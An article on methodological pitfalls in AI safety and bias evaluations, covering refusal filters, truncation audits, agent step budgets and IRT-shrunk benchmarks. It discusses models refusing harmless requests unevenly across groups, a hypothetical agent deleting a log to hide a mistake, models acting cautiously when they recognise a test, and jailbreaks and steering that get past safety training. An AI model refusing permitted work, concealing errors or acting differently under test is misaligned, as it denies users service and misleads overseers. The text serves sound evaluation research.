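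Keyword rules can also make a model look worse than it is. In the main Manacá safety test, the rule found no refusal in 6 of the 218 responses. Menezes and colleagues read those six, found four refusals in unexpected wording and one real failure, and put the rate of harmful compliance at 1 in 218. Checking only those six could lower the failure rate but not raise it, because they would not have included any harmful answer that the rule had mistaken for a refusal.

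The script can misread the target model's answer even when the model follows the requested structure fairly closely. In *When the Ruler is Broken*, Garware and Zisad (2026) tested a small model that classifies security logs by threat type. Their strict script searched for a field called THREAT_TYPE, but the model wrote "Threat Type". The script ignored case but required the underscore, so it found no threat type in any of the 50 outputs and marked them all wrong without raising an error. A more tolerant script scored the same outputs at 76%.

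Both scripts could read the severity field, and both gave 58% accuracy there. This is strong evidence that the script caused the 0%. The 76% is a slightly less certain measure of the model's ability, because the tolerant script also grouped detailed labels into broad categories, which may have added some matches.

Garware and Zisad's strict script made the model look less able than it was. If the model is meant to help defend a network, this mistake would probably lead someone to discard a useful tool. In a test of cyberattack skills, the same mistake would make a model look safer, and a developer who hoped for a low score would have less reason to question a zero.

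## Refusals removed before scoring

Evaluators can discard a target model's refusals before a judge sees them. This is common in bias audits, which compare how a model writes about different groups of people, because "I can't assist with that request" gives the audit nothing to compare. But discarding refusals also removes any evidence that the model refuses requests about some groups more often than others. The practice would be odd in a test of harmful requests, where a refusal is usually the safe outcome.

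### What one filter removed

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, measured how much an audit can lose by removing refusals before scoring. They used 60 prompts about people who were either American or North Korean and had a mental health condition, current or in remission. Each prompt asked how the model would feel about a situation such as renting a room to the person or working with them. Three small open models answered every prompt twice, with the rating scale reversed the second time, giving 360 responses. A second dataset of 360 responses came from prompts that asked what action to take in matters such as housing assistance and work assignments.

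The filter dropped any response that contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or was shorter than 50 characters. Seven instruments scored the rest: two word lists (Bias-Lexicon and HurtLex), the toxicity classifier toxic-bert, and four AI judges.

All the refusals came from one model, Llama 3.1. The other two, Gemma 3 and Mistral, refused nothing.

| Llama 3.1's refusals | North Korean prompts | American prompts | Ratio |
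|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset (feelings) | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 |
| Second dataset (actions) | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

Chance is an unlikely explanation because the 95% intervals for the two ratios start at about 1.5. Coverage was 79% across both datasets and all three models, but in some cases very few answers were left to score. In the second dataset, the instruments had only two of Llama's answers about North Koreans to score, compared with 27 about Americans.

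The filter also flagged four real answers in the first dataset, each several hundred characters long, because a refusal phrase appeared in the middle. All four were about North Koreans. Kashif and colleagues found them by reading all 67 responses the filter flagged in that dataset.

In the second dataset, the filter's original pattern missed 20 refusals, all on North Korean prompts, because Llama sometimes wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the pattern matched only the straight one. With that pattern, the count would have been 38 refusals against 33, a ratio of 1.15 instead of 1.76, and the instruments would have scored the missed refusals as ordinary answers.

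### What happened when the refusals went back in

The researchers then ran the seven instruments on all 154 refusals. Without the refusals, Bias-Lexicon's average score on the first dataset was 2.16 times as high for North Korean prompts as for American ones. Including them lowered the ratio to 1.95. On the second dataset, it fell from 0.98 to 0.81. Including refusals therefore made the group that Llama refused more often look less badly treated.

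Most of this drop is arithmetic. An instrument that finds nothing wrong with a refusal in effect gives it a zero, so:

ratio with refusals = ratio among answers × (share of North Korean prompts answered ÷ share of American prompts answered)

In the first dataset, the three models together answered 137 of 180 North Korean prompts and 160 of 180 American ones, so the formula multiplies any North Korean-to-American ratio by 0.86. One of the AI judges, also Llama 3.1, flagged answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans. By the formula, this ratio should fall to 2.04, and it actually fell to 2.03.

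The effect would be much larger in an audit of Llama alone, which answered 17 North Korean prompts and 40 American ones. If its answers about North Koreans were biased twice as often as its answers about Americans, the ratio of North Korean to American bias rates would be 0.85 with refusals included, which would wrongly suggest that the model treated Americans worse.

HurtLex seemed to be the exception because its ratio rose from 0.79 to 1.18 on the first dataset and from 0.92 to 1.50 on the second. Kashif and colleagues traced the rise to a single entry, "can", which HurtLex lists as a hurtful word. The software split "can't" into "can" and "t", so every refusal matched. Short refusals scored especially high because the score depends on text length. Without that entry, the ratios with refusals included were 0.77 and 0.97.

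The other instruments didn't reveal the difference either. Toxic-bert flagged no refusals. Two Gemma-based judges flagged nearly everything, so their ratios stayed close to 1 with or without refusals. The Mistral judge flagged one refusal out of 154, and the Llama judge flagged 17.

### Why a more accurate judge would not find the difference

Suppose the target model gives the same one-line refusal to a question about a North Korean tenant and to one about an American tenant. A judge that reads one of these responses can assess whether the refusal was rude or unhelpful, but it cannot detect that the model refuses 43 of 60 prompts about one nationality and 20 of 60 about the other, because neither response contains that information. A more capable judge has the same problem, as does a panel of judges that each read one response at a time.

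The Llama judge came closest, citing the refusal itself as unequal service in ten of the 17 refusals it flagged. But it used the same reasoning for refusals of American prompts because it could not compare the two groups.

When an evaluator later averages the verdicts for each group, the comparison can reveal unequal refusals only if the verdicts separate refusals from acceptable answers. If a judge marked every refusal as biased, the averages would differ, as they did by accident with HurtLex, but the reader could not tell whether the model had refused more often or written more prejudiced answers. A simple refusal detector also reads one response at a time, and Kashif and colleagues found the disparity by counting its results for each nationality. The problem is relying only on a question about bias to reveal unequal refusals.

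An evaluator can also show the judge the answers for several groups side by side, as *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) does. The judge in that paper fills in a separate yes-or-no field for whether the model refused some groups but not others. One mismatch may be due to chance when the model's answers vary, so the evaluator still has to count mismatches over many questions.

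### The case for leaving refusals out

Evaluators have good reason to filter out refusals, because scoring a non-answer produces noise, as when HurtLex reacts to the word "can". *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2024) excluded refusals from its toxicity and sentiment scores to avoid skewing the results.

Including refusals can also reward a model for avoiding questions. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for a common score on BBQ, a multiple-choice bias test with an "unknown" option. For questions with too little context to answer, the score is:

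bias score = share of answers that name a person × (2 × stereotyped share of those answers − 1)

Suppose a model names a person in 60 of 100 such questions and picks the stereotyped person in 45 of them. Its score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Another model names a person only 20 times and picks the stereotyped one 15 times, so it scores 0.10, although its choices are equally skewed. The second model should get the better score on these questions because "unknown" is the correct answer.

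A model does not deserve a better bias score for answering "unknown" when the context makes the answer clear. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, took a model's recorded answers to such questions and changed some of them to "unknown". When 5% were changed, the usual score showed a false improvement in 99% of simulations. Counting only the answers that named a person reduced this to 12%. The same thing happened with a real model trained on a larger model's outputs. After training, it named a person in 60% of these questions, down from 99%, and its bias seemed to fall by 20 percentage points. Among the answers that named a person, bias fell by less than five points, and the model's accuracy had dropped by a third.

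This strongly supports keeping refusals out of the content score, as long as the evaluator reports the refusal rate next to it. When Leidinger and Rogers added a safety instruction, Llama 2 refused 98.7% of prompts by their keyword rule, and its score for positive regard towards the groups rose from 29 to 81. Without the refusal rate, a reader would not know that the new score describes only about 1.3% of the model's responses.

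Kashif and colleagues cite three studies as examples of audits that drop refusals before scoring, but all three also report refusal rates by group, so readers can find the disparity. Leidinger and Rogers report them for each category of people. Nakanishi, Sano and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Safety of Japanese Large Language Models in Stereotype-Triggering Prompts*, report them for both categories and narrower groups, and found that Gemma 2 refused more prompts about women than about men. The third, a study of gender bias in OpenAI's models, gives GPT-5's refusal rates for women and men. Dropping refusals is more worrying when audits do it without reporting it and evaluate only the generated content, as Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) describe in *Position*.

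### How often refusals are uneven, and whom they harm

The experiment by Kashif and colleagues shows that an audit can miss a large disparity, but not how often this happens. Only one of the three models refused, and the prompts were designed to bring out bias. All three models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and quantized (compressed to use less memory), so the results may not hold for leading models. One person checked the refusals and one coded the judges' explanations, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed. North Korea is also an awkward choice, because a model may refuse because of sanctions rather than prejudice. Sanctions seem a weak reason to refuse a question about a neighbour, but the country's name alone could trigger the refusal.

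Other studies have found uneven refusals, in the same model and elsewhere:

- Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, report that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos, its two highest rates.
- In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. It refused 17.8% of the English prompts about a "Black person". Gemini refused nothing in either language.
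- *VISTA* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about images of people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the time for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. Qwen2-VL was also uneven, while the other four models never refused more than 2.2% for any group.

Refusals vary so much between models that an average over several models can make one model's disparity look small.

The meaning of an uneven refusal rate also depends on the prompt. A group that is refused more often gets worse service if the requests are harmless, but more protection if they ask for abuse of that group. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, put 41 groups into 800 templates that asked for harmful content about them. Among nationalities, the models refused most often for Mexicans and least often for Americans, Canadians and the French, who therefore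 had weaker protection.

*Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed, 2026) falls somewhere between these cases. When given sentence openings such as "Why are women so...", GPT-5 refused 11.52% of the prompts about women and 0.59% of those about men. More than half of its explanations for refusing the prompts about women named gender discrimination as the expected harm, so many of these refusals may have been appropriate.

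Wyer and colleagues argue that the refused prompts would have produced the most harmful answers, and that GPT-5's scores for women are therefore lower bounds. This is plausible, but their data can't confirm it because GPT-5 never gave those answers. In their sensitivity check, restricting the analysis to completed answers changed the scores for women by less than 0.01, which shows only that the refusal messages had little effect on the averages.

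A content score can stay almost the same while refusals change a lot. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) gave models the option to skip a question or not to answer, and this rarely shifted their measured preferences between groups by more than five percentage points. An evaluator who checks only whether dropping refusals changes the content score could wrongly conclude that refusals don't matter.

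### Reporting refusals as a separate outcome

Kashif and colleagues recommend a two-channel audit that measures the refusal rate for each group and the amount of bias among the answers the model gave. This takes almost no extra work, because the filter has already identified the refusals. For the first dataset, the audit would show that Llama refused 72% of North Korean prompts and 33% of American ones, alongside the content scores.

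The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a refusal. In the first dataset, 28 of the 160 scored responses about Americans and 8 of the 137 about North Koreans began with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answered the question. If these had been counted as refusals, the three models' combined totals would have been 48 for Americans and 51 for North Koreans, and the disparity would have almost disappeared. Kashif and colleagues therefore suggest recording such responses as a third category, as Khorramrouz and Levy do with partial refusals.

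*Qistas* (2026), a fairness evaluation plan published before the tests were run, includes refusal rates among its main results, alongside the share of stereotyped choices among committed answers. The evaluators count consistent refusals by the provider's system as refusals and don't rerun them, since retries could replace them with answers. Vladimirova and colleagues propose that published results include a "Fairness Card" stating how the evaluator defined refusals, whether the analysis kept them, and how often they occurred for each group.

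Comparisons between models need the same care. In one comparison of ten models, *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) omitted ten requests because of refusals, so that every model had answered the same set. This is fair to the models, but the comparison leaves out those refusals. The study also published each model's refusal rates for the female and male versions, which differed.

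Even with both channels, the content score covers only the prompts the model answered, and these may differ between groups. Llama's 17 answers about North Koreans may concern easier situations than its 40 about Americans. Kashif and colleagues cite work by Himelstein and others that steers models past their refusals to obtain the missing answers. Those answers could reveal prejudice that the refusals conceal, but the steered model no longer behaves as it does for its users.

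## Answers cut short or judged by their opening

Evaluators have to recognise refusals before counting or discarding them, and checking only the first words of an answer takes the least compute. Evaluators also save money by capping the number of tokens the target model may write. Both shortcuts are *early exits*, meaning that generation or grading stops before anyone has looked at all the evidence. The script still records a verdict for every run, so coverage can be 100% while some verdicts are wrong.

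Suppose the target model answers the request for a password-stealing program with "I can't help you break the law, but for a security class it would look like this", and then writes the program. A check that reads only the opening words counts this answer as safe. A judge that reads the full output makes the same mistake if a token limit cut it off before the program. If the model instead replies "That laptop isn't yours, so let's talk about something else", a check that searches for standard refusal phrases such as "I can't" counts the refusal as compliance.

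### Checking only the first words

The opening is often a good guide to the rest of an answer. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) cites earlier research finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model that starts by refusing will therefore usually keep refusing.

A study by Wolf and colleagues shows how much an opening check can miss. Splitting a harmful request into tokens in an unusual way can get it past a model's safety training, so they trained models to respond the same way however the text is split. They also tested whether this training made the models refuse harmless requests more often. A script searched the first 200 characters of each answer, roughly 50 tokens, for fixed phrases that signal a refusal. On prompts with eight altered characters, the script missed between 7% and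 30.5% of refusals, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. It missed the most for the training method with the lowest reported refusal rate.

Uneven misses can create a difference between two models that behave identically. If both refuse 10% of harmless requests, and the script misses 7% of one model's refusals and 30.5% of the other's, the reported rates are 9.3% and 7.0%. That gap is large for this study, since six of the seven models in its main comparison had reported rates between 6.4% and 10.8%. Wolf and colleagues therefore rely more on the order of the models than on the size of the differences. But the order can also be wrong when two rates are close. If the script missed 30.5% of refusals for a model with a reported rate of 8%, and 7% for a model with a reported rate of 10%, the true rates would be 11.5% and 10.8%. (The miss rates on ordinary prompts may be lower,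 because the altered characters could have led to odder answers.)

In a test of harmful requests, missed refusals make a safe model look dangerous. If a model refused all 200 requests and the script missed 30.5% of the refusals, the evaluator would report 61 failures. Wolf and colleagues avoided this by having a judge model grade the answers to harmful requests. Evaluators who use a keyword rule can instead read the answers that the rule doesn't mark as refusals, as Menezes and colleagues did.

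Answers that open with a refusal and then comply take more work to find, because they are among the answers the script marked as refusals. Wolf and colleagues report that the script was right on all five of the answers it marked as refusals in a hand-labelled sample. This is weak evidence, since a script that was wrong on four in ten would still pass a check of five answers about 8% of the time. Mixed answers do occur, and the audit by Kashif and colleagues found disclaimers followed by real answers.

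An agreeable opening can also mislead a judge that has the full text. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, collected 50 broken answers, such as gibberish or repetitions of the prompt, from models they had briefly retrained just before the models answered. Many began with a phrase like "Sure, here is", but none contained anything harmful. Llama 3 70B, as the judge, marked all 50 as unsafe. The researchers picked these answers to demonstrate the problem, so the result does not show how often judges make this mistake. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, tell their judge to rate an answer by its content, and give "Sure, but I can't help with that" as an example of a safe answer.

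### Limiting the length of the answer

Evaluators have known since at least 2024 that the length limit on answers affects the measured success of attacks, which is why HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, set a standard limit of 512 tokens that year.

The same 512-token limit was too short for the Manacá comparison. Menezes and colleagues recorded which answers reached the limit, found that up to 32% had, and generated all five models' answers again with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The shorter limit had also let Manacá write more than its competitors, because it has a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens and theirs have 32,000 to 49,000. A larger vocabulary usually contains longer pieces of words, so the same number of tokens holds more text. In a test of harmful requests, that gives a model more room to produce something harmful. Raising the limit for every model doesn't remove this difference,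 but it stops mattering once nearly all answers finish.

Answer length limits can vary within a study. Wolf and colleagues allowed 256 tokens for answers to their main attack and 128 for two others. If a model's answers typically became harmful at around token 150, the main attack would appear to work and the other two to fail. The researchers warn against comparing success rates across the attacks because their search budgets differed. The unequal token limits are another reason not to compare them.

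A cap on answer length can also cause grading errors later in the pipeline. To deal with the broken answers, Antonelli and colleagues added a second model that rejects invalid answers, which then count as safe. They tested it on 300 human-labelled answers from a benchmark that cuts answers off at 150 tokens. The second model rejected some harmful answers because they were incomplete. Harmful answers counted as safe rose from 6 to 26, while safe answers counted as harmful fell from 21 to 16. When the researchers told the model that answers might be cut off, the counts returned to 6 and 21, and it still rejected all 50 broken answers. This is an easy fix for the grading, but it can't recover the text after token 150.

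Reasoning models are especially sensitive to token limits because they write out long working before they answer. Wang and colleagues tested whether models stick to a correct fact when a user insists on a false one. Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached the original limit in 95.7% of its attempts, but in only 8.1% when the limit was raised to 24,287 tokens. Unfinished attempts passed less often than finished ones, so the original limit probably made the model look more willing to give in than it was. In a test of harmful requests, a limit would tend to have the opposite effect, because working that stops before any harmful detail appears counts as safe.

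### How much a truncation audit can rule out

Wang and colleagues also checked how much truncation could have distorted their results. They tested nine models in four categories, which gives 36 combinations. For each one they calculated:

possible shift = share of answers truncated × (pass rate of truncated answers − pass rate of complete answers)

They treat the absolute value of this product as an upper bound on how far truncation could have moved the pass rate, and flag any combination where it is four percentage points or more. Of the 36 combinations, 35 were below that threshold.

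For example, a test might have 1,000 harmful requests and count each safe answer as a pass. Of the answers, 880 are complete, and 792 of those (90%) are safe. The other 120 reach the cap, and the judge marks 72 of them (60%) as safe. Multiplying the share of answers that reach the cap (12%) by the gap between the two pass rates (30 points) gives 3.6 points, so the result passes the audit. The evaluator reports 864 safe answers and a failure rate of 13.6%.

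The 3.6 points are the difference between the overall pass rate, 86.4%, and the pass rate of the complete answers, 90%. The product therefore measures how much the result would change if truncated answers passed as often as complete ones, not the most that truncation could have hidden. The 48 truncated answers that the judge marked as harmful would have stayed harmful however they ended, because the judge in this study counts partial help as unsafe and disregards any warnings. But the 72 that looked safe could all have become harmful. If the judge was right about the text it saw, the true failure rate is between 13.6% and 20.8%. Truncation could have hidden failures in up to 7.2% of runs, twice the audit's figure, and the audit's correction would have lowered the failure rate when the true rate could only be the same or higher.

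The bound fails completely when truncated and complete answers pass equally often. If half of all answers reach the cap and 95% of each group look safe, the product is zero, even though up to 47.5% of all answers could have turned harmful had they continued past the cap.

Wang and colleagues' results for harmful requests show how much the two measures can differ. The last column below assumes that every complete answer was safe and that every safe-looking truncated answer would have become harmful.

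| Model | Answers truncated | Gap in pass rate | Product | Largest share of runs with a hidden failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.9% | −44 points | 10.1 points | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | −32 points | 3.8 points | 8.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.0% | −26 points | 3.1 points | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0% | −12 points | 1.7 points | 12.3% |

The DeepSeek model passes the audit easily, but truncation could have hidden almost as many failures in its answers as in those of the one model the audit flagged. The real numbers are almost certainly much lower than these maximums. Wang and colleagues consider their bound conservative because a truncated answer often already shows whether it will pass. That is a good reason to trust the judge's reading of the truncated text, but it gives little evidence about what the model would have written after the cutoff.

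For all nine models, truncated answers to harmful requests passed less often than complete ones. Complying usually takes more words than refusing, so an answer that is unfinished at the cap is more likely than average to become harmful. However, some truncated answers would never have become coherent. Qwen3-30B-A3B exceeded the threshold because it got stuck repeating garbled characters, and a higher cap would only have produced more of them.

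A direct test is to let the model finish a random sample of the truncated answers that looked safe, then have the judge grade them again. With an open model, the evaluator can continue exactly where the answer was cut off. Some commercial APIs only allow a new attempt with a higher length limit, which may produce a different answer, so the evaluator should repeat the attempt several times.

### An early exit that loses little

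Stopping early can work well if the decision to stop depends on the answer's content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a defence in which a classifier reads an answer while the model is writing it. The researchers trained the classifier on partial answers labelled by whether the complete answer was harmful. It learned to estimate, after every token, how likely the whole answer was to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer.

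To test whether the output classifier stops answers early enough, the researchers took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The system blocked 96.70% of the attempts. For each attempt the output classifier blocked, they cut the answer where the classifier would have stopped it and had a language model grade the part a user would have seen. Only 117 of these partial answers were already harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

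This is good evidence that a classifier can recognise a harmful answer before the harmful part arrives. But the 1.17% is a share of all attempts, including some that a separate input classifier blocked before any answer could reach the user. If the output classifier had stopped 1,000 answers, 11.7% of them would already have been harmful when it stopped them. The system also didn't block 330 attempts. Even if all 330 produced harmful answers, an evaluator who counted every block as a success would overlook the other 117, about a quarter of the harmful answers that users could see.

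The same experiment shows why fixed token caps are risky. Apart from those 117, the partial answers were harmless up to the point where the classifier predicted harm. A judge that saw only the partial answers would have rated them safe, including any that would have become harmful a few sentences later. When Sharma and colleagues invited people to attack an earlier version of the system, a bug let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. That was enough to make one report look at first like a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field.

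### Agents that run out of budget

Agents need a limit on steps, tokens or both, because some would otherwise keep trying indefinitely. A truncated answer may already contain part of the harmful material, but an agent that runs out of budget halfway through a cyberattack usually has no result to score, so it gets a zero and the model looks safer.

The UK AI Security Institute found that models can solve some cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Suppose a model attempts 100 cyber tasks, solves 30, gives up on 50 and runs out of budget on 20. Its score is 30%, but with a larger budget it could be from 30% to 50%.

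The truncation audit would give a possible shift of 7.5 points, because the model solved 37.5% of the tasks it finished and none of the unfinished ones. That estimate is too high if the unfinished tasks were much harder than the rest, and too low if the model was close to solving most of them. Reading the 20 transcripts would give some idea of which is more likely.

Running those 20 tasks again with a larger budget would settle more of the question. At the institute's average of around $10 per run with a limit of 50 million tokens, this would cost about $200, or somewhat more because these are the long runs. An evaluator who also records the time and token count at which each task was solved can use a single set of long runs to work out what the score would have been at any smaller budget. This works only if the agent doesn't know its budget, since an agent that knows it has ten steps left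 may behave differently from one with a thousand.

In tests of misbehaviour, a low step limit can hide the failure. An agent might break a database at step 40 and delete the log at step 45 to conceal its mistake. A test limited to 30 steps would end before the deletion, and more attempts with the same limit wouldn't reveal it. A step limit can also make an agent look worse than it is. If the agent copies a password into a temporary file at step 29 and would have reported and deleted it at step 32, the transcript given to the judge includes the copying but not the report or the deletion.

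*EarlyEval* proposes predicting how a run will end, which has the same problem. A predictor could be right about most runs and still miss the few in which behaviour changes late, so an evaluator would have to test it on complete runs that include such changes.

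## Testing on a subset of a safety benchmark

Leaving an item out of the test saves the whole run, including the call to the judge, whereas predicting how a run will end saves only the last part of it. A random subset only adds noise, but researchers have tried to do better by picking the most informative items. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks. The usual aim is to reproduce the full benchmark's scores or its ranking of models. A subset can do this well and still leave out the items on which a new model would fail in an unexpected way.

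### Choosing items with item response theory

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) shrank six safety benchmarks. The largest reduction was on AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories. Six prompts were enough to rank models in nearly the same order as the full set.

Their method uses item response theory, a statistical framework from human testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a model answers an item safely is:

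P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the model's general level of safety, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose θ equals b answers safely half the time. The chance of a safe answer rises with θ, and it rises more steeply around b when a is larger. To estimate a and b, someone first has to run a group of earlier models on every item.

The information that an item provides about a model's θ is:

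information = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) peaks at 0.25 when P is one half. An item is therefore most informative when it separates models sharply and the evaluator can't predict how the model being tested will answer.

Adaptive selection uses this formula to choose a different set of items for each target model. Spagliardi and colleagues took the procedure from *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which applied it to capability tests:

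1. The program starts with θ = 0, roughly the average of the earlier models.
2. It calculates the information of every unused item at the current θ and picks the item with the highest value.
3. The target model answers that item, and the judge grades the answer.
4. The program estimates θ again from all the verdicts so far. A safe answer raises the estimate and an unsafe one lowers it.
5. The program goes back to step 2 until it has used up its budget of items.

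If every item had a = 1.5, for example, the program would first pick an item with b near 0. A safe answer would raise θ to about 0.49, so the next item would have b near 0.49. An unsafe answer would instead lower θ to about −0.49, so the next item would be easier.

### What the rank correlation measures

Spagliardi and colleagues repeatedly set aside ten models and calibrated the items on the others. They then compared how the ten models ranked on the chosen items with how they ranked on the full benchmark. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. For each benchmark, the table gives the smallest number of adaptively chosen items that reached a correlation of 0.90. On SafetyBench, adaptively chosen items had not reached 0.90 when the researchers stopped testing.

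| Benchmark | All items | Items chosen | Correlation, adaptive choice | Correlation, random choice of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

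On AIR-Bench, six adaptively chosen items clearly beat six random ones, but with 38 items the correlations were 0.94 for adaptive selection and 0.93 for random. Random items did slightly better on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, where they reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) also notes that random sampling is often competitive with more elaborate methods.

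One possible reason for the SafetyBench result is that the study had only 29 models for it. After setting ten aside, the researchers estimated two numbers for each of 11,435 items from only 19 models, and with so few models an item can look highly discriminating by luck. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured this effect by splitting their models into two halves. On AdvBench, the 25 most discriminating items in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other, or 68% after a statistical correction.

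A ranking with a correlation of 0.91 can also contain noticeable mistakes. If a ranking of ten models put the safest model fourth but kept the others in the correct order, the correlation would be 0.93. The 0.91 is an average over 70 to 100 random divisions of the models, so some of the rankings were presumably worse.

This may be good enough for a developer who compares many versions of a model during training. But the correlation doesn't measure whether the subset found the failures that the full benchmark would find. Six items can cover at most six of AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories, which leaves at least 308 untested. An average category has about 18 items. If a new model gives harmful answers to all 18 items in one category and safe answers everywhere else, it scores 99.7% on the full benchmark and ranks near the top. An evaluator with the full results can find the 18 failures by looking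 at each category separately, but an evaluator with six items probably sees none of them, even though the subset ranks the model correctly.

The verdicts on an adaptive test don't give a failure rate either. The program looks for items that the model has an even chance of passing, so a very safe model can fail about as many as a less safe one if the benchmark has enough hard items. The evaluator can estimate the full score from θ, but this estimate uses the behaviour of earlier models to predict the results on untested items.

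### Why adaptive selection avoids the alarming items

Suppose a model has θ = 1 and two items have a = 1.5. The first item has b = 1, so the model answers it safely half the time, and its information is 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.56. The second has b = −4, and nearly every model passes it. The formula gives this model a 99.94% chance of a safe answer, so the item's information is only 0.0012, about 450 times less, and the program will almost never choose it. Information adds up across items, so 450 items of the second kind would narrow the estimate of θ about as much as one item of the first.

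This makes sense for ranking models. But the item with b = −4 might be a plain request for help with a chemical weapon, which almost every model refuses. If a new model complied, that would be the most alarming result of the evaluation. The formula gives a chance of about 1 in 1,800 that it would comply, but this assumes that the model's answer depends only on its general level of safety. If further training had removed the model's refusals on this subject, the true chance could be close to 100%, and its answers on other subjects might not reveal the change.

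Even if the item gets into the test, the final number hardly reflects how unusual the failure is. In the update, each verdict pulls the estimate of θ by a(x − P), where x is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. At θ = 1, the pull is −1.5 for failing the easy item and −0.75 for failing the item with b = 1. A failure with a predicted probability of 1 in 1,800 therefore counts about as much as two ordinary failures, and someone would have to read the individual verdicts to notice it.

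Some items can never be selected. Before choosing a fixed subset to use for every model, Spagliardi and colleagues discard items whose verdicts have a variance of 0.01 or less. With at most 82 models, a single dissenting verdict puts the variance above that limit, so the rule removes exactly the items on which all models agree. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also removed such items, along with unanswered ones, for a total of 188 out of 5,255. This does no harm in a study of how the existing models differ, because an item with identical verdicts can't separate them. But a shortened benchmark used to test a new model will miss any failure on an item that all the earlier models passed.

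*HealthAgentBench* (2026) removes a category of medical tasks if every tested agent passes every task in it. The benchmark is meant to challenge the best agents, so running easy categories would waste money. A safety benchmark with the same rule would stop testing for a kind of risk as soon as current models handled it well, so its users would not notice if a later model handled it badly.

The two-parameter model also treats safety as a single trait. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the single-trait assumption on 134 models across eight benchmarks, leaving out another 35 models because the judges had failed to score at least one of their answers. One general factor explained 47% of the differences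 between models, and three factors explained 77%. How strictly a model refused was almost unrelated to how truthful it was. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted each benchmark separately, which avoids mixing refusals with truthfulness, but AIR-Bench alone covers hundreds of risks.

Item response theory can also help to find models with unusual patterns of verdicts, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones, even if their overall scores look normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calculated how improbable each model's verdicts were, given its θ. To test this check, they instructed models to be especially cautious on only some items, as a model might be if it recognised parts of a test. The check flagged at least 80% of these cases, at a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary models. But they ran it on 196 items. An adaptive test contains few items that are much easier or harder than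 the model's own level, so it would give the check little evidence.

### Keeping only tasks of middle difficulty

Tests of agents take so much compute that dropping even half of the tasks is attractive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes keeping only tasks with a pass rate between 30% and 70% among earlier agents. The reasoning again comes from item response theory. If P is a task's pass rate, P(1 − P) is 0.25 at 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and only about 0.05 at 5%.

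On seven agent benchmarks, the rule removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks, and the rank correlation with the full benchmark averaged about 0.94. Random subsets of the same size often did nearly as well on average but were less reliable. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, the worst random subset had a correlation of 0.54. Ndzomga concludes that the choice of tasks to exclude matters most, especially excluding the hardest ones, because a task that nearly every agent fails adds more noise than signal to a ranking.

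The hardest tasks may be the main reason to run a test of dangerous capabilities. Suppose a benchmark includes a simulated cyberattack that no earlier agent has completed. The rule removes it because its pass rate is zero. If a later agent can complete the attack, the shortened benchmark will not detect that ability. In a test of harmful behaviour, the rule would remove every item that more than 70% of earlier models handled safely, including those on which a failure would be most surprising.

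Ndzomga does not recommend the rule for absolute claims about what an agent can do, and advises reporting rankings instead of scores. When Ndzomga used subsets to predict the scores of a random fifth of the agents, the best selection method for each benchmark explained only 54% of the variation in scores on average, although the rank correlation was 0.90.

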